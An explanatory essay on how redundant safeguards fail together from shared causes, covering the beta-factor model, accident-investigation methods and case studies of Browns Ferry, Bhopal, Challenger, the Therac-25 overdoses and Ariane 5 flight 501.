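# When several safeguards fail together: accident investigations from Browns Ferry to the Uber crash and the 737 MAX

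## What makes safeguards independent, and how an investigation tests it

Aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and cars have several protections against the same danger because their designers assume that parts will break and people will make mistakes. If each protection rarely fails, all of them should almost never fail together. This reasoning holds only if the failures are unrelated, which is hard to check in advance. After an accident in which every protection failed, investigators try to establish whether the failures coincided by chance or had a common cause.

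A safeguard is any device, procedure or person meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident, such as a relief valve, a checklist or a pilot. The initiating event is the first fault or outside event in the sequence, which the safeguards have to contain. Redundancy means having more than one safeguard or component able to do the same job, such as two identical electric pumps side by side. Diversity is redundancy whose parts differ in design, location or principle, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. An electric pump and a diesel pump in separate buildings are an example.

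Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards from one shared cause. An engineer can see redundancy and much of the diversity on a drawing of the plant, but not independence, which also depends on who maintains the parts, what stands next to them and any shared features that everyone has forgotten.

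### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose that a plant has two safeguards and that each fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the safeguard has to act. The chance that both fail on the same demand is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed. If the two are independent, the first failure makes no difference to the second, and the sum is simple:

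1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that the safeguards share, and that this cause always disables both. One tenth of each safeguard's failures, or 1 in 10,000 demands, is then common to the pair. The other nine tenths, 9 in 10,000 demands, remain independent. Both safeguards fail if the shared cause strikes or if two separate failures happen to coincide:

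1/10,000 + (9/10,000 × 9/10,000) = 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1/10,000

The pair now fails about a hundred times more often than first calculated. Once the first safeguard has failed, the chance that the second fails too is about 1 in 10, rather than the 1 in 1,000 the designers assumed. Each safeguard on its own is as reliable as before, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would not notice the change.

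Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that is shared. It is the crudest model of its kind, as the software manual PTC's *Beta Factor Model* acknowledges, because it assumes that the common cause always disables every component in the group. The 10 per cent used here is also a round number, not a measurement. Still, the model shows that separating two safeguards properly can improve reliability more than adding a third. If the third safeguard is exposed to the same cause, multiplying the individual failure probabilities gives one joint failure in 1,000,000,000 demands, but the model still gives about 1 in 10,000. Keeping two safeguards and cutting the shared fraction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent improves the figure to about 1 in 91,000.

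The weak point is the value of beta. Analysts usually begin by looking for similarities between components. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. This works for shared features that somebody has thought of. A hidden dependency is something safeguards share that the designers or operators had not recognised or acted on. If the analyst has not recognised it either, it adds nothing to beta, and the calculated result moves back towards one in a million.

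### Five kinds of sharing

Five kinds of dependence between safeguards recur in major accidents of the past half-century. Safeguards may contain identical parts or rely on one sensor, so that a single flaw or false reading defeats them all. Operators may switch safeguards off, or stop responding to them, because of nuisance alarms, which are warnings or automatic actions when no real hazard exists. Automation may weaken the human fallback, the person expected to take over when it fails, because people monitor a machine less closely once they expect it to work (automation complacency). One event, such as a fire or flood, may reach several safeguards that are in the same place or share a power supply. One organisation's schedule and budget may also affect every safeguard at once, through the testing, maintenance and staff they all depend on.

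Schedule and budget pressure is the hardest of these to find by examining equipment. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Karen Marais and Nancy Leveson describe how it builds up as managers in different parts of a company each try to meet a local target for cost or output. The defences decay over time, even though no single decision looks dangerous. An inspector who examined any one safeguard might find it slightly worn and see no cause for concern.

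### From wreckage to findings

Investigators start with the damage and work backwards. They use flight recorders and computer logs to establish what each device sensed and commanded, and when. If two channels go wrong at the same instant, that suggests they share an input. Wreckage and laboratory tests help determine whether a part broke before the accident or because of it. Investigators can also recreate the conditions in a simulation, change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. They use interviews and internal documents to learn what instruments don't record, such as who knew of a weakness, how long they had known and what they decided to do about it.

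Investigators can find it hard to get people to talk. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, a 2008 report by Michael Walker and Kym Bills, sets out the approach of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's independent investigator. The ATSB's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Its investigators interview people in confidence and can require witnesses to answer even when the answer may incriminate them, but Australian law keeps the bureau's reports out of civil and criminal proceedings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a different difficulty. It brings manufacturers and operators into an investigation as parties because they know the machine best, but *Sources of Failure* (Chris Johnson, 2003) quotes a warning from the research organisation RAND that these companies are likely to be defendants in the lawsuits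 that follow.

The NTSB states its main conclusion as a probable cause. Its manual, which the ATSB quotes from RAND's study, defines this as the conditions or events that "most probably caused the accident to occur". A contributing factor is generally less direct. Neither term assigns legal blame, but RAND reported that lawyers on all sides treat the probable cause as a guide to liability. The ATSB avoids the word "cause" for that reason, and does not rank its factors. Under its "but for" test, a factor contributed if, without it, the accident probably would not have occurred or been as severe, or another contributing factor probably would not have occurred, where "probably" means a likelihood above 66 per cent.

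Before a factor gets that far, ATSB investigators have to show that it existed, and then that it had an influence. They list the evidence in a table, noting how strong each item is and whether it supports or opposes the finding. They also look for missing evidence that should exist if the finding were true, and for other explanations that would fit equally well. They start by assuming that the finding is unproven, and general plausibility is not enough to prove it. For example, if there is no cockpit voice recording, they cannot conclude that poor teamwork played a part just because experts widely believe it did.

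The "but for" test alone cannot show whether safeguards were independent. If three safeguards failed and any one of them would have prevented the accident, all three failures pass the test, and the list of factors is the same whether the failures were a coincidence or had one origin. To tell these cases apart, investigators have to trace each failure back and check whether the failures share an origin. The ATSB's "link-by-link" method suits this work because investigators using it assess each factor in relation to the next one in the sequence rather than to the accident itself.

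The further back a cause lies from the accident, the less certain its contribution becomes. The ATSB gives the example of a ship that runs aground after a tired officer makes a mistake. If it is 67 per cent likely that the shift roster produced the fatigue, and 67 per cent likely that the fatigue produced the mistake, the likelihood that the roster led to the mistake may be as low as 45 per cent. If each link were 90 per cent likely, the figure would be just over 80 per cent. A management decision that weakened several safeguards usually lies several links back, so the most important shared causes may also have the weakest evidence.

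### What an investigation cannot see

Major investigations start from failures, so a flaw shared by two safeguards does not prompt one if nothing tests them. Accident reports can therefore show that a dependency was real, but they cannot provide a value for beta, because they leave out the occasions when the safeguards held.

The same gap distorts judgements about people. According to *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, over 70 per cent of critical incidents in large complex systems are typically attributed to human error. That figure would mean more if someone had also counted the same actions on days when all went well. Erik Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod (2019), in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, point out that people at work constantly trade thoroughness against efficiency and that these adjustments are generally useful. After an accident, the same kind of adjustment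 is treated as the error.

Hindsight has a similar effect on warnings. A memo about a doubtful sensor seems prescient once the sensor has failed, but when it arrived it may have been one of forty memos, most of them about things that never went wrong. Johnson finds the same mistake in judgments of whole companies. Investigators who know that a severe accident happened infer that the company must have had a "pathological" attitude to safety, when the record often shows that it evaded one problem and worked hard on another.

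Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace causes. A valve might stick because nobody serviced it, which might be because the maintenance crew was short of staff, and that shortage would have its own causes. The ATSB concedes that its method can lead investigators to factors that nobody could practicably change, and it wants a clear rule for stopping. But such a rule would depend on what somebody could repair as well as on what happened.

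### Leveson's objection to "cause"

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to explaining accidents as chains of events at all. She argues that the choice of an initiating event is arbitrary because an analyst can always add an earlier one, so the "root cause" depends on where the analyst decided to stop. When the purpose is to assign blame, the search tends to end at someone suitable to blame. Leveson examined a set of aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the reports blamed somebody, usually the operators, without explaining why the operators had acted as they did.

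Analysts can agree that two events happened and still disagree about what connects them. Suppose an operator types a wrong code and the machine obeys it. One analyst might connect these events through the operator's carelessness, another through a confusing display, and a third through poor training or the lack of an industry standard. Each explanation completes the chain of events but puts the blame in a different place. Leveson wants the analysis to include all of them. Her MIT course notes, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, call the wish for a single answer "root cause seduction" and warn that it leads organisations to fix symptoms and have the same accident again.

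Some accidents happen although every component does what its designers specified, because the components interact in a way that nobody foresaw. A search for the failed safeguard will then find none. Adding another safeguard, the obvious remedy if an accident is seen as a chain to be broken, may also make matters worse. Leveson reports that in flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the extra code that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Marais and Leveson add that a backup can conceal a design error and make engineers less keen to look for one. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly routes to safety. They would sooner remove the hazard, use a less dangerous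 material or loosen the connections between parts. That is good advice where it is possible, but some hazards, such as an aeroplane's altitude, cannot be removed.

Investigators have a reasonable defence. The ATSB accepts much of the complaint about the word "cause", and its investigators use a model that covers organisations as well as individuals. But it insists that a model is only a guide to where to look, and cannot prove that a factor existed or mattered. Investigators could cite culture and commercial pressure after almost any accident, but people can and do challenge a claim that the accident would probably not have happened without a particular decision. Australia's aviation regulator told an inquest that the 66 per cent threshold might be too low, and the Queensland State Coroner thought it misconceived to apply such a figure to human behaviour. The ATSB replied that the figure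 only indicates what "probable" means, and that a much stricter standard would leave few findings about organisations.

Some evidence supports this last worry. The ATSB cites a 2007 analysis of US commercial aviation accidents in which only a small proportion of the factors in the reports concerned organisations or their risk controls, and it connects this with the NTSB's practice of judging each factor against the accident itself. Leveson therefore seems to be right about the way many reports turn out, and that the choice of links is partly a matter of judgement. But her broader kind of explanation still needs proof. Saying that budget pressure weakened three safeguards is a causal claim, and somebody has to show that each one would probably have held without the pressure.

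## A reactor fire, a gas leak and the loss of Challenger, 1975 to 1986

A shared cause is easier to prove when it leaves physical traces. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama did most of its damage in a space of about 40 feet by 20, and investigators could trace the loss of equipment to the cables that ran through that space. Decisions that managers had made months or years earlier helped cause the Bhopal gas leak in 1984 and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and people still argue about the causes of both.

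### Browns Ferry, March 1975

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps have to keep its fuel under water for many hours. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which owned Browns Ferry, gave each reactor redundant cooling systems and split their wiring into two "divisions". Either division was supposed to be able to cool the reactor if the other was lost entirely. Cables for Units 1 and 2 ran from a shared control room into the cable spreading room directly beneath it, and from there to the equipment.

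On 22 March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry were resealing a hole they had opened to add cables through the wall between the spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building. They were checking for leaks with a candle, and the air pressure was slightly higher on the spreading-room side, according to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975). The flame ignited the temporary polyurethane seal, and the fire spread through the wall. Carbon dioxide from a fixed extinguishing system helped limit the damage in the spreading room to a few feet, but the reactor building was dense with cables. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) gives the number of cables damaged, or presumed damaged, as 1,611. As the insulation burned away, bare wires touched each other and their metal supports, and pumps and valves lost control power.

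The fire affected both of the divisions that cooled the reactor, mainly because of the wiring for some indicator lamps. The lamps only showed whether circuit breakers were open or closed, but they drew current from the control circuits of the boards that operated the reactor's motor-driven valves. The designers had put a resistor in each lamp circuit to isolate it from the control circuit, so they treated the lamp cables as belonging to neither division and let lamp cables from both divisions run in the same trays. When the fire shorted these cables, boards in both divisions failed.

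The NRC found two further reasons. Metal conduits carrying cables from both divisions passed close to open trays full of combustible insulation, and the metal could not protect the cables from a fire of that size. Some cables also shared a tray, which broke TVA's rules. An inspector checking the plant against those rules could have caught the shared tray, but would probably have approved the lamp circuits.

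Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence. Operators shut the reactor down at 12:51, about half an hour after the fire began, and three minutes later they lost electrical boards that supplied cooling equipment. At about 1:00 the valves on the main steam lines closed, which cut off the steam that drove the ordinary feedwater pumps. The pressure in the reactor was too high for the large pumps that still worked to push water in. At 1:20 the operators opened relief valves by remote control and released steam into a pool of water until the pressure was low enough for a condensate booster pump, part of the plant's everyday equipment, to supply the reactor. The relief valves lost their compressed air at about 6:00 and closed again, after which only the small pumps that served the control rods could add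 water. Workers restored the valves at 9:50 that evening and established normal shutdown cooling the next morning.

Accounts differ on how close the fuel came to being exposed. An article in *Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC attached to its record, reports that the water never fell below 1.22 metres above the fuel, compared with a normal level of 5.08 metres. It lists several other ways to supply water, including pumps from Unit 2, that the operators did not need. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum, 2015), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the lowest level at about 18 inches (0.46 metres) above the fuel and calls the fire a near miss. By either figure, the fuel stayed covered. But the alternatives in the article were mostly improvised. The pump that saved the core worked because it did not depend on the burnt cables, and it was not one of the safeguards TVA had provided for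 such an emergency.

The NRC's special review group (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) also warned against hindsight in its report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (NUREG-0050). Regulators had approved construction in 1966, when many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident. That is a fair defence of the lamp circuits but a weaker one of the cabling as a whole. In a document that Lochbaum reproduces, dated a year and a day before the fire, federal inspectors complained that the cable installations fell short of the plant's own safety analysis and of good industry practice, and nobody had corrected these faults by the time of the fire.

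Reviewers looking for other hidden dependencies found that the power cables for all three fire pumps ran through a single tunnel, so a fire there could have stopped every pump. TVA agreed to add a diesel pump elsewhere with a separate water source. It also removed the lamp cables, coated exposed cables with a fire retardant and moved 44 of the 90 conduits that ran alongside cable trays. The NRC accepted these changes but conceded that "complete physical independence cannot be achieved" in a plant already built.

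The national rules came in November 1980, in a regulation called Appendix R. Owners whose redundant systems shared a fire area could separate them with a fire barrier rated for three hours, a barrier rated for one hour, or more than 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in it. The last two options also required detectors and automatic extinguishers. Cline, von Riesemann and Chavez later examined the 20-foot distance for the NRC at Sandia National Laboratories. Some of the fire barriers turned out to be poor. Lochbaum reports that one cable wrap with a one-hour rating failed a test in under ten minutes. Many owners responded by replacing separation with plans for workers to operate equipment by hand if both sets of cables burned. In late 2015 about a third of US reactors, including those at Browns Ferry, complied with neither the 1980 rules nor an alternative set from 2004.

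### Bhopal, December 1984

Unlike at Browns Ferry, most of the safeguards at the Bhopal pesticide plant of Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, were out of service when the accident began. The plant stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank, and about 40 tonnes of toxic vapour escaped into the densely populated city. The official death toll was 2,153. Some unofficial estimates exceed 16,000, according to IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database*, a collection of accident summaries from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, because nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town next to the plant.

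The first safeguard was refrigeration, which kept the liquid cold so that any reaction would start slowly. If pressure rose, a relief valve would open and send the vapour to a scrubber, a vessel in which caustic soda would neutralise it. A flare tower could burn vented gas, and a curtain of water sprays was meant to react with any that still escaped.

Managers had shut off the refrigeration in June 1984. Union Carbide's investigators, as quoted in *UCC’s Report*, a page on a campaign website, wrote that the tank was at 15 to 20°C before the accident instead of the required temperature of about 0°C, and that the lower temperature would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". The scrubber had been out of use since 23 October, and the flare for a few days, according to ARIA, the French government's accident database. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage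 of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) explains that the flare was awaiting repairs to corroded pipework. The relief valve worked, protecting the tank and sending the vapour through the scrubber, which was not running.

The staff had little reliable warning because, according to ARIA, the tank's temperature, pressure and level indicators were faulty. That may help explain why operators ignored the pressure readings, a failure noted in *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019).

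The water curtain was available, but its jets did not reach high enough and it was not designed for a release on that scale. The scrubber normally received vapour at little more than atmospheric pressure, whereas the runaway reaction raised the tank to nearly 14 bar and 200°C. A working scrubber and flare would probably have destroyed some of the gas, but not all of it. A reaction violent enough to overwhelm one was likely to overwhelm the other, so even in good repair they were not independent safeguards against this hazard. Refrigeration had the best chance of preventing the disaster because it would have acted while the reaction was still small.

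Cost-cutting is the usual explanation for the state of the plant, but the evidence for it is uneven. The plant was losing money as pesticide sales fell. *The Trade Union Report on Bhopal* (1985) found that managers had cut the MIC production crew from twelve to six and the maintenance crew from six to two. Running without refrigeration also saved money. The flare, however, had a corroded pipe, and the scrubber was on standby because the plant had stopped making MIC in October. The budget may have delayed repairs, but the dates alone cannot prove it. Managers did take one safeguard after another out of service while the tanks still held more than 80 tonnes of MIC.

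Union Carbide's first investigation did not settle how the water got in, and the question remains in dispute. A 1988 study by Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consultancy hired by the company, concluded that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place. Kalelkar pointed to altered plant logs and argued that water from routine pipe-washing, the main rival explanation, could not have travelled through so much pipework and past closed valves. But the study was part of the company's defence, and the company has never publicly named the worker. BTW Media reports that the Bhopal trial court accepted the pipe-washing explanation, finding that workers had not properly isolated the pipes and that the tank had lost the nitrogen pressure that would have kept water out. Kok and colleagues think that nobody will ever know the exact route.

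Sabotage would explain how the accident began, but not why the refrigeration was off or the scrubber idle. Union Carbide argues more persuasively that no safety system could have contained a reaction with so much water. If that is right, the company was storing MIC in bulk without adequate protection against a foreseeable hazard. JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, notes that the refrigeration was there to slow MIC's reaction with water and other contaminants. The company's own remark that cold storage would have allowed extra time also counts against the idea that nothing could have helped.

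### Challenger, January 1986

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. A presidential commission led by the former secretary of state William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Each ring was about a quarter of an inch thick and ran round a casing 12 feet across. Putty shielded the rings from hot gas. If gas got past the putty, its pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, and an identical secondary ring lay behind in case the primary leaked. Before every launch, NASA also held a formal review at which engineers could raise objections.

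NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup seal. A test in 1977 had already cast doubt on the backup. When a booster ignited, pressure made the casing swell more between the joints than at them, so the two halves of each joint bent apart. This "joint rotation" widened the gap the rings sealed by roughly a twentieth of an inch in about six-tenths of a second. Gas pressure could hold the primary ring against the widening gap, but the secondary had no pressure behind it and could lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers estimated that the secondary would reliably take over if the primary failed within 170 milliseconds of ignition, but probably would not after 330.

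Further tests in 1982 showed that the secondary ring stopped working once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. That December NASA reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that it had no backup. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so the programme needed a waiver, which headquarters granted in March 1983. The case for flying was that the primary ring had a good record and that the secondary would fail only when the parts fitted together unusually loosely. The Rogers Commission found that many people at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, still believed that the secondary ring provided a backup, and that some of Thiokol's paperwork still carried the old classification.

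Meanwhile hot gas was damaging the rings. Engineers first saw erosion on a primary ring in 1981. They cut test rings more deeply than any flight had eroded one, and because these still sealed, they concluded that there was a safety margin. The leak test probably made the damage worse. Technicians checked the seals by pumping air between the two rings, and when they raised the pressure to be sure of finding leaks, the air blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the primary ring. In April 1985 gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and eroded the secondary ring too. Marshall then imposed a formal launch constraint, which its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived for every flight that followed.

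Cold weather affected both rings at once. A compressed ring has to spring back quickly to keep a widening gap sealed, and the commission found that the rubber sprang back five times faster at 75°F (24°C) than at 30°F (−1°C). It estimated that the failed joint was at about 28°F. Because both rings were made of the same rubber and were at the same temperature in the same widening gap, a third ring of the same kind would have added little protection.

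The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy and others challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, and the company reversed its advice. It wrote in its signed recommendation that "if the primary seal does not seat, the secondary seal will seat", although NASA had formally stopped relying on the secondary seal three years earlier. The engineers had weakened their case by concentrating on flights with damaged rings, some of which had launched in warm weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, the link between cold and damage was clear. Rings were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

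Many people concluded that managers had knowingly sacrificed safety to keep to the schedule. NASA had promised as many as 24 flights a year and was far from achieving that. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his superiors in July 1985 that a failure of the joint could kill people. During the break in the conference, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. But it also thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if those making the final decision had known all the facts, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they knowingly took the risk.

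The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct, but concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed NASA's rules. She describes a sequence that repeated for years. Engineers noticed damage to the joint and formally acknowledged a higher risk. They then ran tests and analyses, found grounds for calling the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return supported the decision, and engineers judged the next anomaly against a standard that already allowed for the last one. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, schedule pressure influenced decisions through shared assumptions about what counted as a good enough reason to stop.

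Vaughan's account fits the years before 1986 well. Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the erosion in August 1985 rather than hiding it, and NASA regularly postponed launches for other faults. Her account fits the evening before the launch less well, because several engineers had not come to see the risk as normal and argued openly against launching. Vaughan answers that their case did not meet the standard of numerical proof that Marshall usually expected. That may be true, but waiting for warmer weather was safer, and demanding such proof before stopping a launch put the schedule first, a choice managers can make without believing that they are risking lives.

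The strongest evidence for Vaughan's account came from the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. After Challenger, NASA had redesigned the joint, changed its managers and reorganised its safety oversight. Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and the new managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter.

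## Software that replaced or duplicated a safeguard in Therac-25 and Ariane 5, 1985 to 1996

Challenger's second O-ring was a poor backup because it was so similar to the first. Two copies of a program are even more alike, because they do not age differently and an input that makes one fail will make the other fail too. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six massive overdoses after its maker had replaced hardware safeguards with software. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost both of its guidance units, which ran the same software, within about a twentieth of a second.

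### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. Electron treatment used magnets that spread the beam over a safe area, while X-ray treatment used the target and a cone-shaped filter that made the dose even. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times that of electron treatment. The main danger was therefore a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

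The state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French firm CGR. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, devices that prevent the beam from coming on unless the equipment is in place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose to omit some of these interlocks, as Leveson and Turner found in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). One program now set the beam, moved the turntable and checked its position, so an error in the program could both create the hazard and disable the safeguard against it.

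One programmer had written this software over several years. It grew out of the Therac-6 program and used routines from the Therac-20 to handle electrons. In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could produce it. The analysts counted only hardware faults and random disturbances in the computer. They left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

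On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator preparing an electron treatment typed "x" for X-ray out of habit. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one she had requested. She pressed "P", for "proceed", and the same thing happened. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him. He died five months later. He had been prescribed 180 rads, and simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

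AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died the following month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing quickly.

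Once the operator had entered a prescription and reached the bottom line of the screen, the program took about eight seconds to set the beam and its bending magnets. It was supposed to keep checking for corrections during that time. But the checking routine ran once for each magnet, and at the end of its first run it cleared the flag that triggered the check, so it missed any later correction completed within the eight seconds. A separate part of the program, running at the same time, did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam kept its X-ray settings, and the software did not compare them with the turntable's position. Operators became more likely to trigger the fault as they gained experience, because they typed faster.

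The same fault made the display show a low dose. The concentrated beam overwhelmed the ion chambers, which measured radiation, so they registered far too little. The machine shut off the beam only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error but had never injured anyone through it. At a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week when new students arrived, then ran for months without trouble. After the Tyler accidents, Borger traced the blown fuses by experiment to the students' unorthodox ways of correcting typing mistakes. These set off the Tyler error, but the Therac-20's independent protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so the error looked like a minor electrical problem. The Therac-20's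 clean record was therefore poor evidence of how its software would behave in a machine without those circuits.

The remaining safeguard was the operator, but frequent stoppages had accustomed operators to carrying on. Many faults appeared only as the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most stoppages were harmless, so the messages had in effect become nuisance alarms. After a "treatment pause", an operator could press "P" to continue up to five times before having to reset the machine. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator saw "no dose" on the display and tried again four times, which was standard practice. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had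 told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. It is hard to call these operators careless, because the machine classified a massive overdose as a less serious kind of fault.

AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It modified the switches and told hospitals the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that figure to explain why they had not suspected an overdose when a patient developed unexplained burns in December 1985. AECL also told them it knew of no similar injuries. Canadian regulators had asked AECL in November to make the machine end treatment after a dose-rate fault, and to add a turntable check that did not depend on the computer. AECL reduced the number of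 retries allowed after a fault from five to three and did not add the check. After the second Tyler accident, AECL told hospitals to remove the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath it.

The sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different error. During setup, the program used a one-byte number to show whether it still had to check the turntable, with zero meaning that no check was needed. The program made several hundred passes and added one to the number on each. A byte holds at most 255, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the position used for lining up the patient. The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

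AECL corrected both errors, but the US Food and Drug Administration no longer trusted software alone to keep the machine safe. The final changes included a separate sensor on the turntable and a hardware circuit that cut the beam after one excessive pulse. AECL's quality assurance manager acknowledged that changes planned after the Tyler accidents but not yet installed would have prevented the last overdose.

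Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was no official investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, so much about the software's development remains unknown. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the first three overdoses, though they thought software was the likelier explanation at Hamilton. Their case against removing the interlocks does not depend on identifying those errors. Two unrelated errors had produced the same hazard, and a safeguard outside the computer could have stopped the beam in both cases even if nobody knew about either error.

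### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, each with its own computer, to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The units had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost the same as that used on Ariane 4.

The rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Searchers recovered both units near the launch site in French Guiana, and an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions read their memories. The recovered data, along with simulations that reproduced the failure, strongly support the sequence of events in the Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

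The Ariane 5 failure began with a function that aligned the rocket's inertial reference units before launch and was still running in flight. The function calculated horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program stored this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can represent very large values, and then converted it to a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

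Suppose, to use invented figures, that the value reached 8,000 during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. It would fit easily. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so if the value grew in proportion it would reach

5 × 8,000 = 40,000

which is 7,233 too large. Some computers would keep only the lowest 16 bits and store the wrong number, 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. Ariane's detected that the number did not fit and raised an error. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting the fault, recording the details in memory and shutting down its processor.

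The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the ignition command. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. As it failed, the active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data and which appeared to show that the rocket had swung off course. The computer turned the nozzles of the boosters, and then of the main engine, as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as its designers intended.

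A second identical unit helps against random hardware faults, which are unlikely to disable both units on the same flight. But both units ran the same instructions on practically the same measurements, so once a design fault had disabled the first, the second was certain to fail too. Gérard Le Lann pointed out in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a study for the French computing institute INRIA, that adding more identical units would not have prevented this. Le Lann argued that engineers must either prove that a design is correct or use units that differ.

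Different software in one of the two units might have saved the flight, but only if its programmers had not made the same assumption about horizontal velocity. The rule to shut down after an error was also a shared weakness. According to Lions, it came from the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to switch off a faulty unit and rely on its twin. Here the rule switched off two healthy units, which the Board thought could have continued to supply their best estimates.

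The programmers had analysed the code and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. They protected only four, because each check added to the computer's workload, which they aimed to keep below 80 per cent. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Partners at several levels of the project approved the decision and also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the units. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data.

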